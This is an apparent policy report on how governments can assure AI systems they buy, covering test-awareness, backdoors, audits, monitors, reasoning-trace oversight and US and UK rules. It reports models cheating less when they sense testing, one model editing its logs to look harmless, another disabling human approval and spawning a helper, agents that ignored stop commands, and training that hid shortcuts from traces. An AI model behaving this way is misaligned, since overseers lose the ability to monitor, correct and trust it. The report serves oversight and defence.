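One small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports the comparison for a single task and calls the result very tentative.

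If those rates held, a tester who ran the task 20 times with the extra line would have a 23 per cent chance of seeing no cheating, compared with about one in 4,000 without the line. If a test is too obviously a test, an office could easily approve a model that cheats in a third of such tasks.

Testers have tried to suppress models' awareness of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to testing, partly by comparing prompts that called a scenario fictional with prompts that called it real. They then adjusted the model's activations to weaken those patterns. The model mentioned tests less often and, according to CNAS, misbehaved more. With Opus 4.6, the same approach modestly increased some misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect elsewhere. thezvi,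 in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also do this in real use.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is also imprecise. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cites findings that suppression can affect how a model judges the user's intentions, and that unrelated adjustments sometimes work just as well. An increase in misbehaviour after suppression may therefore have little to do with the model's belief about being tested. Evidence from reasoning traces is also inconsistent. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about testing. Knecht and colleagues, however, found at most small effects on the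 answers of several openly available models.

A simpler remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. Government offices are well placed to do the same because they have real case files and requests that a supplier has never seen. They would also benefit from running each test with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and treating any difference in behaviour as a finding.

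### Checking the training data and history

Checking how a developer made a model avoids the problem that the model may behave well only during testing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filters that look for poisoned material and records of what data the developer used and where it came from, but they consider both significantly underdeveloped. Existing filters mostly judge the quality of text. This was enough to stop most of the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, but a careful attacker would write better text.

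Cryptography could make the training records much harder to falsify. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. During training, a developer could fingerprint the training program, every batch of data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals, and deposit the fingerprints with an outside body. An auditor could later start from one saved copy, repeat the training on the recorded data and check that the result matches the next copy. In principle, the developer could instead supply a mathematical proof that it had carried out the recorded calculation, without revealing the data, but for a frontier model this would take an enormous amount of computing.

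Repeating part of the training gives only partial protection. If a developer divides training into 1,000 intervals and someone secretly adds data in one of them, an auditor who repeats 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of choosing that interval. If the tampering affects 60 intervals, the chance of choosing at least one of them is above 95 per cent. The repeated training also won't match the original exactly, because large computers produce tiny numerical differences each time. The auditor therefore has to allow for some difference, and a small change might go unnoticed.

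A complete record could establish that a particular model came from particular data and that nobody altered it afterwards. Checking for later changes matters because an attacker can edit a finished model without poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who inserted backdoors into two finished models by editing their parameters, using 15 examples and their poisoned counterparts. The backdoors often worked nearly every time, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. Comparing the delivered file with the last recorded copy would have revealed the changes, while inspecting the original training data would not. The same comparison would detect tampering if someone downloaded an open model, poisoned it and republished it under a similar name.

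Such a record could not show that the data was harmless. If a developer unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents, the proof would confirm that the developer had used them. The record also could not rule out misalignment that arose without sabotage, such as a model learning to produce whatever a flawed grader scores highly. It would cover only the steps up to the delivered file, not the instructions an agent later receives or the documents it reads.

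### What a clean audit is worth to a buyer

Outside evaluators of frontier models often work with limited access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests such models, had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Both assessments examined how far the models could speed up AI research, so a government buyer could not use either as evidence that the models have no backdoor or secret loyalty.

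Suppose instead that a buyer commissions an audit for hidden flaws and it finds none. The clean result multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by *m*/(1 − *f*), where *m* is the share of flawed models that the audit misses and *f* is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The table applies this to a buyer who initially puts the chance of a flaw at 10 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. The calculation treats every miss as a clean result and assumes no false alarms, which makes the audits look slightly better than they are.

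| Audit that finds nothing | Access needed | Flaws missed in trials | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench investigator with chat only | Chat | 64.5% | 6.7% |
| AuditBench investigator with its best tool | Plain-text API | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Average AuditBench tool, hardest models | Varies by tool | 77.8% | 8.0% |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-reply backdoors | Model file | 12.2% | 1.3% |

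If auditors with only outside access find nothing, the buyer can conclude that the model has no obvious flaw in the situations they tried. This is useful because some behaviours are easy to find. For example, the chat-only investigator identified models with an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. But the audit should barely reduce the buyer's suspicion of a backdoor whose trigger the auditors had no reason to try, or of a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

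With full access to the model file, training data and records, the buyer can draw stronger conclusions. It may be able to confirm that the delivered model is the one the developer trained, that the training data contains no known poisoned examples, and that the model probably has no simple backdoor with a fixed reply. The last row of the table applies only to backdoors of that kind, in models far smaller than those governments are buying. A subtle loyalty or a backdoor with an unreliable trigger could still go undetected by every method described here.

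Developers with full access to their own models do not claim certainty either. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are a supplier's judgements about its own product, so a buyer would want someone else to examine the same evidence.

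Each new version would need a new audit. An audit as long as METR's, which lasted ten business days, would take almost half of the Pentagon's 30-day target for bringing new models into use.

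## What can be checked while the system is in use?

An audit before deployment can miss a hidden flaw, and a new version can introduce others, so an office also has to check the system during use. It can record what the system does, repeat its tests, monitor for harmful actions and restrict or stop an agent. These checks cover real work on the office's own documents, which an audit does not. The main difficulty is that serious failures are rare, so most of a monitor's alarms are false.

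### Records an investigator can use

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to prepare decisions on housing claims. A caseworker approves the agent's draft refusal of one claim, and the claimant appeals eight months later. By then the supplier has replaced the model twice and someone has rewritten the agent's instructions. To find out why the agency refused the claim, an investigator would need:

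- the exact model version, its settings and its standing instructions on that day
- the request and the claimant's file as the model received them, including any hidden text
- every source the agent consulted, in the version it read
- every tool the agent used, with what it sent and what came back
- the agent's permissions, and who granted them
- the agent's full output
- what the caseworker changed, who approved the result and how long they had the draft open.

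The agency has to save the output because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running the same request again may produce a different answer. If the old version of the model is still available, though, the investigator can test possible causes. Suppose the agent ignored a doctor's letter, and the landlord's PDF contains a suspicious hidden line. The investigator could run the saved case 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If the agent ignores the letter 45 times with the line and 3 times without it, the line is almost certainly the cause, and the agency should search its other files for it.

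An agent's own account is a poor substitute for such records. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that every meaningful action should leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", so that people can reproduce an outcome without relying on the model's account. The software that runs the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it. To reveal tampering by staff, the software can put a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the agency deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body every day, even its own administrators cannot rewrite earlier days' entries unnoticed.

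Full logs copy medical details or state secrets into another database, which needs as much protection as the original files. But without a record of the caseworkers' edits, the agency can't tell whether human review changes anything. If caseworkers approve 98 per cent of drafts unchanged in under a minute, either the drafts are very good or the caseworkers aren't reading them. The agency could find out which by planting a few known errors in the drafts and checking whether caseworkers catch them.

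### Testing again when something changes

British officials advise departments that an AI system has "no 'final version' to validate against". Their *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) calls for teams to reassess risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and stress-test live services.

A system's performance can change even though nobody has altered the model. This is called drift, and a new benefit rule or a different mix of claimants can cause it. Staff can look for drift by checking a random sample of drafts each month, but a small sample will often miss it. Suppose 2 per cent of drafts contain an error and staff check 200 a month. They would expect to find four errors. Chance alone would produce nine or more in only about 2 per cent of months, so nine is a sensible alarm level. If the error rate then doubled, staff would find nine or more errors in only about 41 per cent of months.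 If they checked 1,000 drafts a month and set the alarm at 30 errors, they would detect the doubling in the first month about 95 per cent of the time.

A new model needs a full retest because it can improve in one respect and get worse in another, which a single test could miss. For example, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's trap test, but it attacked outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's exercises.

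Saved cases make retesting much easier. An office can run the old and new models on the same 1,000 cases and examine each case where their answers differ. If the old model got 960 right and the new one gets 970, overall accuracy has improved, but the new model may have corrected 30 errors and made 20 new ones. If most of those 20 errors affect claimants who have fled a violent partner, the office should not switch yet.

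### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose agents in a large department take a million actions, of which ten are harmful. An automated monitor checks every action, catching 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it will catch 9.5 of the ten harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real.

At five minutes each, staff would need about 830 hours to examine the alarms. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users accounted for two actions a day, the million actions would be one day's work, and reviewing the alarms would take more than 100 full-time staff. Reviewers would also see so few real cases that many would probably start dismissing alarms unread. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless action in 105,000 while still catching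 95 per cent of the harmful ones.

This problem already affects monitoring of real traffic. A Google DeepMind team used AI raters to check a model's reasoning and replies to 50,000 random user prompts for several kinds of bad behaviour. The team warned that many of the positives were probably false.

Triage reduces the load by putting each alarm through a second, more careful check before a person sees it. Suppose this check passes on 90 per cent of the real alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones. The department can also narrow permissions. If most agents can only read files, it may need to monitor only the 50,000 actions that could delete, send or change something. Suppose the restrictions also prevent five of the ten harmful actions.

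| Arrangement | Actions monitored | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000,000 | 9.5 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Monitor and second check | 1,000,000 | 8.6 of 10 | 200 | 4% |
| Monitor and narrower permissions | 50,000 | 4.8 of 5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| All three | 50,000 | 4.3 of 5 | 10 | 30% |

The second check misses about one real case in ten, and it would remove fewer false alarms if it made the same mistakes as the monitor. Narrower permissions don't cause real cases to be missed, and they prevent some of the harm outright, but they make the agents less useful. With all three measures, staff would have about 14 alarms to examine and could hold each irreversible action until someone had reviewed it.

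The 95 per cent catch rate is hard to establish. Ten real cases are too few to measure it, and staff would not know about the ones the monitor missed. A department would have to plant harmful actions to test the monitor, and the result would apply only to actions like those.

Rare faults are also hard to score with the British toolkit. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5 per cent. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions would score 1 if the team considered a single action, but 5 if it considered a million, because at least one fault would be almost certain. For a system in daily use, teams should assess likelihood over many actions.

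Permissions work only if the agent cannot ignore or change them. Crovitz and colleagues describe how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. Read-only access would have prevented this. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, citing a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions. GPT-6 Astra could switch off human approval for its hourly helper only because it had access to that setting.

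Permission settings can restrict a model to reading and writing text, but they cannot stop it from producing a misleading intelligence summary. To catch such summaries, an office still depends on checking samples against the sources.

### What reasoning traces add

Suppose an agent preparing a budget opens a personnel file. A monitor that sees only this action can't tell whether the agent was looking up salary costs or searching for a password after being refused access to something else. The agent's reasoning trace may make this clear. In coding tasks, monitors that read traces can catch far more cheating than monitors that see only actions and outputs.

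Traces can also mislead, as Anthropic found when it at first believed Mythos 5's written claims that the real systems it attacked were simulated.

The best reason to rely on traces is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, so the trace has to contain the relevant information. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) cautions that this doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace. In practice they usually can, because models learned to reason in ordinary language. But the argument is much weaker for easy tasks. Leaving one paragraph out of a summary takes hardly any reasoning, so a model could do it without mentioning it in the trace.

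Traces will probably become less useful as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers examined how much a model can work out without a trace and how well it can control what it writes in one. Better text prediction and some design changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some safety researchers think this has begun, and that they said in September that GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text.

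A buyer may not know how far to trust a particular model's traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its traces than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist.

Training can also teach a model not to mention the shortcuts it takes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, describes a small run in which training acted on the model's reasoning trace as well as on its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. The run did not contribute to any released model.

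Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the traces, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a similar run where training did not act on the trace, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the drop in the first run happened because training acted on the trace.

If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to actual cheating, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in its traces fell from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its traces alone would have concluded that it was cheating less when it was cheating more.

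One small run cannot show how strong this effect would be in other models, but it gives a government buyer good reason to ask whether the supplier has ever rewarded or penalised a model for what it wrote in its traces. An office can safely use traces to block an action, because blocking does not train the model. But if the supplier later uses the blocked cases to train a new version to write cleaner traces, the office may lose those warnings.

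### Treating a model as an insider

Governments already have programmes for staff who might misuse their access, and Pistillo and colleagues want to extend them to AI models. The US government's definition of insider risk covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency would not need to decide whether a model has intentions. But most existing rules define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model that reads the same files as staff.

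Pistillo and colleagues propose that an agency test each model in the conditions of its job, monitor it continuously, and block and report any misaligned action. The agency would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model, withdraw its permissions and review the case. They base this partly on the continuous vetting of staff with security clearances and the monitoring of users on classified networks.

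Nadella takes a similar position for businesses. He would treat all frontier models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He would assume from the start that a model is compromised, and puts less weight on judging whether it deserves trust. He also says that users remain responsible whatever assurances a supplier gives, and that no model should verify its own work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells software that could provide the surrounding controls. The advice is still sound, because testing can't yet rule out hidden flaws.

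The comparison with cleared staff holds best for access. Limiting what an insider can reach, logging what they do and revoking their access all work the same way for a model, whatever the cause of the bad behaviour. In some ways a model is easier to supervise, because an office can record everything it does and test it on the same difficult scenario 50 times, which would be impossible with an employee.

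But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Vetting officers examine a person's past, debts and foreign contacts. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training history, which the supplier holds. Nobody has shown that the threat of punishment would deter a model, which has no career to lose. A model might also follow instructions hidden in white text in a bidder's proposal, which a clerk would not do.

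The greatest difference between a model and an employee is that an agency may run thousands of copies of one model. If one employee is disloyal, most of the others are probably still trustworthy, but a flaw in a model is likely to be in every copy, so the agency might have to suspend them all at once. A new version of a model is also more like a new recruit than a retrained employee, so the agency should test it before giving it the previous version's access.

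Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that models may pose a higher risk than staff, because programmes for staff are already running. That shows only that models receive less scrutiny. Staff programmes have also had serious failures. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, hid for decades that he had passed secrets to a foreign state.

### Stopping the system and going back

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, once had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her entire inbox. According to Crovitz and colleagues, the agent had continued despite many attempts to stop it. A stop control therefore has to cut off the agent's access from outside, by cancelling its passwords and keys and clearing any tasks still waiting to run, rather than send a message asking the agent to stop. The control also has to cut off any other agents that the agent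 started. If an official had shut down GPT-6 Astra after it set up its hourly helper, the helper could have kept running with every available permission.

Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. That person also needs to know what state the work will be left in. If an agent stops after sending 4,000 of 10,000 benefit letters, the agency must know which claimants received one. Practising a shutdown would reveal such problems before an emergency.

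Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or its data. It is possible only if the supplier still offers the old version, so the buyer's contract should require this. Rollback does not correct decisions already made. If a benefits agency makes 400 decisions a week and discovers after six weeks that a new model misreads tenancy agreements, it has 2,400 decisions to reconsider. With good records, it can identify the ones that involved a tenancy agreement. Actions that cannot be undone, such as disclosing a secret or dropping a bomb, need a check beforehand.

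Sometimes an office has no acceptable earlier version of a model to return to and must work without the model. The Pentagon would find this hard with Maven, which has replaced several older systems. Any office that depends on a model needs staff who can still do the work without it, even if more slowly.

Offices that use the same model benefit from telling each other about incidents. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 actions and 50 offices each record 20,000 actions a month. Each office would see the fault about once every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would see about ten cases a month, enough to notice a pattern. Nadella wants such reports to explain what went wrong and which controls failed. The British toolkit encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks with the Government Digital Service, which could collect reports of actual incidents in the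 same way.

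## What do current rules and frameworks require?

Few rules require government offices to carry out the checks described so far. American law now requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI and to assess its largest systems, but those assessments are not due until 2028. American civilian agencies and the British Ministry of Defence already have broader duties. Most of these rules treat hidden faults as a security problem caused by an attacker. Hardly any require evidence that a model has no unwanted aims that arose without an attacker.

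### The 2026 defence act

Congress sets American defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for the 2026 fiscal year became law on 18 December 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many of these provisions aim to speed up adoption, and six directly concern assurance.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the Secretary of Defense to put in place a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks, and serialization attacks, in which a saved model file carries malicious code that runs when someone loads it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It must cover a system's whole life and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Staff must also learn to recognise weaknesses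 specific to AI.

That list would cover a bidder's hidden instruction or a model file that someone swapped on a server. It would not obviously cover the GPT-6 Astra agent that gave its helper every permission and switched off human approval, because nobody had attacked it. The required standards are meant to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", and neither occurs when a model goes wrong through ordinary training.

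Section 1513 applies similar thinking to suppliers. The Pentagon must draw up a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI, covering insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and then write the standards into its procurement rules. They would bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. Officials must weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the weighing will be even-handed, given that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy put speed first. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the list of threats in that section doesn't name it.)

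Section 1533 comes closest to requiring assurance. It creates a team under the head of the CDAO to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, which the Secretary must then use to assess every "major" system. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, records of how developers made each model, and intervals for validating it. Assessors may reuse work by other agencies, so the Pentagon may not have to repeat tests that CAISI has already run.

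A system is major if it is in operational use, at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil and Maven almost certainly qualify. Most agents that staff build on GenAI.mil would not qualify by themselves, since they probably have far fewer than 500 users. Assessors could count these agents as part of the portal, but would then be assessing the portal rather than what any one agent does with a benefits file or a target list.

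Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A cyber unit of 50 people using a model with its usual safeguards removed would fall below the user threshold, even though test results from the last two years suggest that a misaligned model could do the most damage in such a setting.

The section has other weaknesses. It sets no consequence for a bad assessment, so a system that fails its assessment could stay in use. The list of team members includes technology chiefs and buyers but not the Pentagon's independent testing office, though the Secretary may add it. The team's purpose is partly to enable "rapid development or procurement", so the same people must speed up the adoption of AI systems and assess them.

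The framework's requirement to comply with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service takes to be the Pentagon's own, could still cover misalignment. One of the principles the department adopted in 2020 is that AI should be governable, which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Taking that principle seriously would mean asking for evidence from tests like those in which models tried to get round access controls, but a hurried assessor could accept a statement that an off switch exists.

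Section 1534 sets up a task force on sandboxes, which are isolated environments where staff can try AI without touching live systems. An office could use one to test an agent on copies of real files before giving it access to the originals. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the section does not directly address how an experiment moves from the sandbox into real work, when someone would have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

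Section 1535 creates a steering committee, led jointly by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer, to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, up to artificial general intelligence. The act does not define that term, but Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that an earlier draft defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The committee must propose technical and policy limits on such systems and examine whether commanders could override them (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). This is close to the problem of misalignment, but the committee produces a report and has no staff or budget of its own. If it meets only as often as the act requires, it may meet three or four times before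 the report is due.

Section 6603 covers the intelligence agencies, including their use of publicly available models on classified networks. It calls for testing standards for common uses of AI. Testers would judge a model's performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and "trustworthiness", among other qualities. Kraus adds that a companion provision, section 6602, requires each agency to track much the same qualities in the AI it buys or builds. A backdoor would make a model untrustworthy, but two agencies could test for trustworthiness in very different ways.

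### Which deadlines has the Pentagon met?

Seven of the dates that the act set for the Pentagon in these sections had passed by December 2026:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1534 | Set up the sandbox task force | 1 April 2026 |
| 1535 | Set up the steering committee | 1 April 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Adopt the AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
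| 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for contractors | 16 June 2026 |
| 1534 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals | 1 August 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on how well AI security practices work | 31 August 2026 |
| 1533 | Name lead organisations for each type of AI use | 1 January 2027 |
| 1535 | Send Congress the steering committee's report | 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
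| 1533 | Finish assessing all major systems | 1 January 2028 |

The public record does not show whether the department met the first seven. As of 30 June, three months after the deadline for setting up the steering committee, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the committee. This is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline, because the act did not require an announcement. Most of the other evidence goes to congressional committees in briefings and reports, but the department must publish the unclassified part of the steering committee's report.

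The later dates matter more because GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, could operate for almost 25 months before the law requires anyone to finish assessing it. Basumallik and colleagues accept that the task is difficult and that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time, but they think this timetable risks defeating the team's purpose. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made the mismatch worse by giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due.

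Section 1521 of the act also shortens an existing check by introducing mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud systems to operate. This addresses the complaint that approval takes too long, but it does not widen what the approval covers.

### Weapons and the systems that advise on them

An older and stricter rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 act now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. The Pentagon does not have to report again if a waiver lasts longer than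 expected, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require this.

The directive governs weapon systems, and a language model that ranks targets for an officer is not itself a weapon, even if the officer accepts nearly all its suggestions. The President's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The House has proposed extending the policy to AI that influences decisions about force, including systems for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", a description that closely fits Maven.

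### The 2027 bill

The 2027 act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's version had cleared only its Armed Services Committee. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text, which the House Rules Committee planned to take up the next day. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the two chambers still seemed to be taking different approaches, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

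Two House proposals would affect assurance most. A subcommittee published both in May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. These drafts show what House members wanted and are not a reliable source for the terms of the final bill.

The first would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, seriously degrades a mission or "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". Near misses would count too, if they could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A designated official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm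 that it had been corrected before anyone continued using the system.

This definition depends on what the system did, not why. If an agent on GenAI.mil extracted a secret key to read messages it had no permission to see, staff would have to report it whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a backdoor or the agent's own persistence. The proposal would therefore cover misalignment without anyone having to prove it. It would also protect staff and contractors who report in good faith, and give investigators access to logs and information about the model. Its main limit is that someone has to notice the fault first, so an intelligence summary that omits a paragraph without any indication would not be reported.

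The second proposal would have the CDAO set up a process for deploying new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include adversarial testing, a supply-chain risk check and a register that tracks each system's versions, performance and security. Existing testing rules would still apply. The register would help anyone investigating a past decision.

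But the draft would require the CDAO to measure only how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, not how many faults the tests find or how many appear afterwards. Reporting only these times to Congress each year would give the office a strong reason to cut the slowest tests.

The contents list in the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for technology that automatically checks how well AI systems protect their data. It also includes changes to the faster testing route that Congress created a year earlier for new software programmes.

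### American civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact uses of AI, where the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, such as their access to housing, benefits, jobs or health care. Having a person approve each decision doesn't by itself exempt an agency from these rules. The agent that drafts refusals of housing claims would almost certainly count as high-impact, particularly if caseworkers approve nearly every draft unchanged.

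Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions
- assess its likely impact, including the quality of its data, and have someone independent review the assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who use it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
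- give people who lose out a way to appeal
- consult users and the public.

The agency must stop any use that does not meet these conditions, which is a stronger sanction than anything in section 1533. The rights of appeal also give an agency a source of evidence that armed forces rarely have. For example, a claimant who knows that the tenancy agreement was in the file can reveal an error that the caseworker missed.

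The memorandum requires much less evidence about hidden faults. An agency that cannot see a supplier's model or data may test the model by querying it and studying its answers. This is often the only practical choice and can produce a fair estimate of ordinary error, but it is the weakest way to look for a backdoor.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency has to report waivers to the budget office, review them every year and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are also exempt if participation is voluntary where possible and the chief AI officer keeps track of them.

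The rules do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. By law, these systems include all classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. They exclude routine business software for tasks such as payroll and personnel, so a Pentagon program that screened job applicants on an unclassified network would not be exempt simply because the Pentagon owned it. But the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses of AI in the public inventory, so an outsider may never learn that such a program exists.

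Evidence of compliance comes mainly from the agencies themselves, which publish inventories, plans and summaries of waivers. The budget office's list of more than 3,600 AI uses comes from this reporting. An entry can show that an agency says it tested a program, but not how many cases it tried, how many failed or whether reviewers caught planted errors. The Bureau of Prisons' planned system for assigning security levels to inmates would be a good case for publishing these results, because inmates cannot opt out of the prison service.

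A later memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, addresses political bias, the hidden fault that agencies could most easily have found without a rule. It requires agencies to include terms in their contracts for language models saying that the model should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must also provide basic documentation and a way for users to report bad answers.

### Britain

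The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), is the most complete binding rule considered here. It is a directive, not a law, but ministry staff must follow the parts marked as mandatory. It applies to suppliers through their contracts.

The directive covers AI from planning and design through testing, use and later changes. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety and security, keep the assessments up to date, and refer more serious risks to more senior people. This gives somebody a duty to look at the whole workflow, which no single American official has under the 2026 act. But the directive doesn't specify what evidence is enough, so a team could follow every step for a planning assistant without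 measuring how often its reviewers notice an omission.

For the rest of government, the testing framework and the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* mentioned earlier are guidance, so a department that ignores them breaks no rule. They give good advice, such as retesting after the model changes and monitoring live services. The main binding duty is transparency, which requires central departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The record shows that a tool exists and roughly how it works, but it does not have to include test results that would let a reader judge the tool.

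A department could make the guidance binding on itself by refusing to fund projects that lack a test plan. Some officials think binding rules would soon go out of date. That is a fair objection to detailed thresholds, which might have gone out of date twice in 2026 alone. It is a much weaker objection to a simple duty to retest when the model changes, since that duty would apply to any model.

### NATO, Australia and the European Union

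NATO members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and governability. The governability principle is almost the same as the Pentagon's and includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each member puts them into practice through its own rules.

Australia's government AI policy requires most national agencies to name officials accountable for the use of AI, but exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

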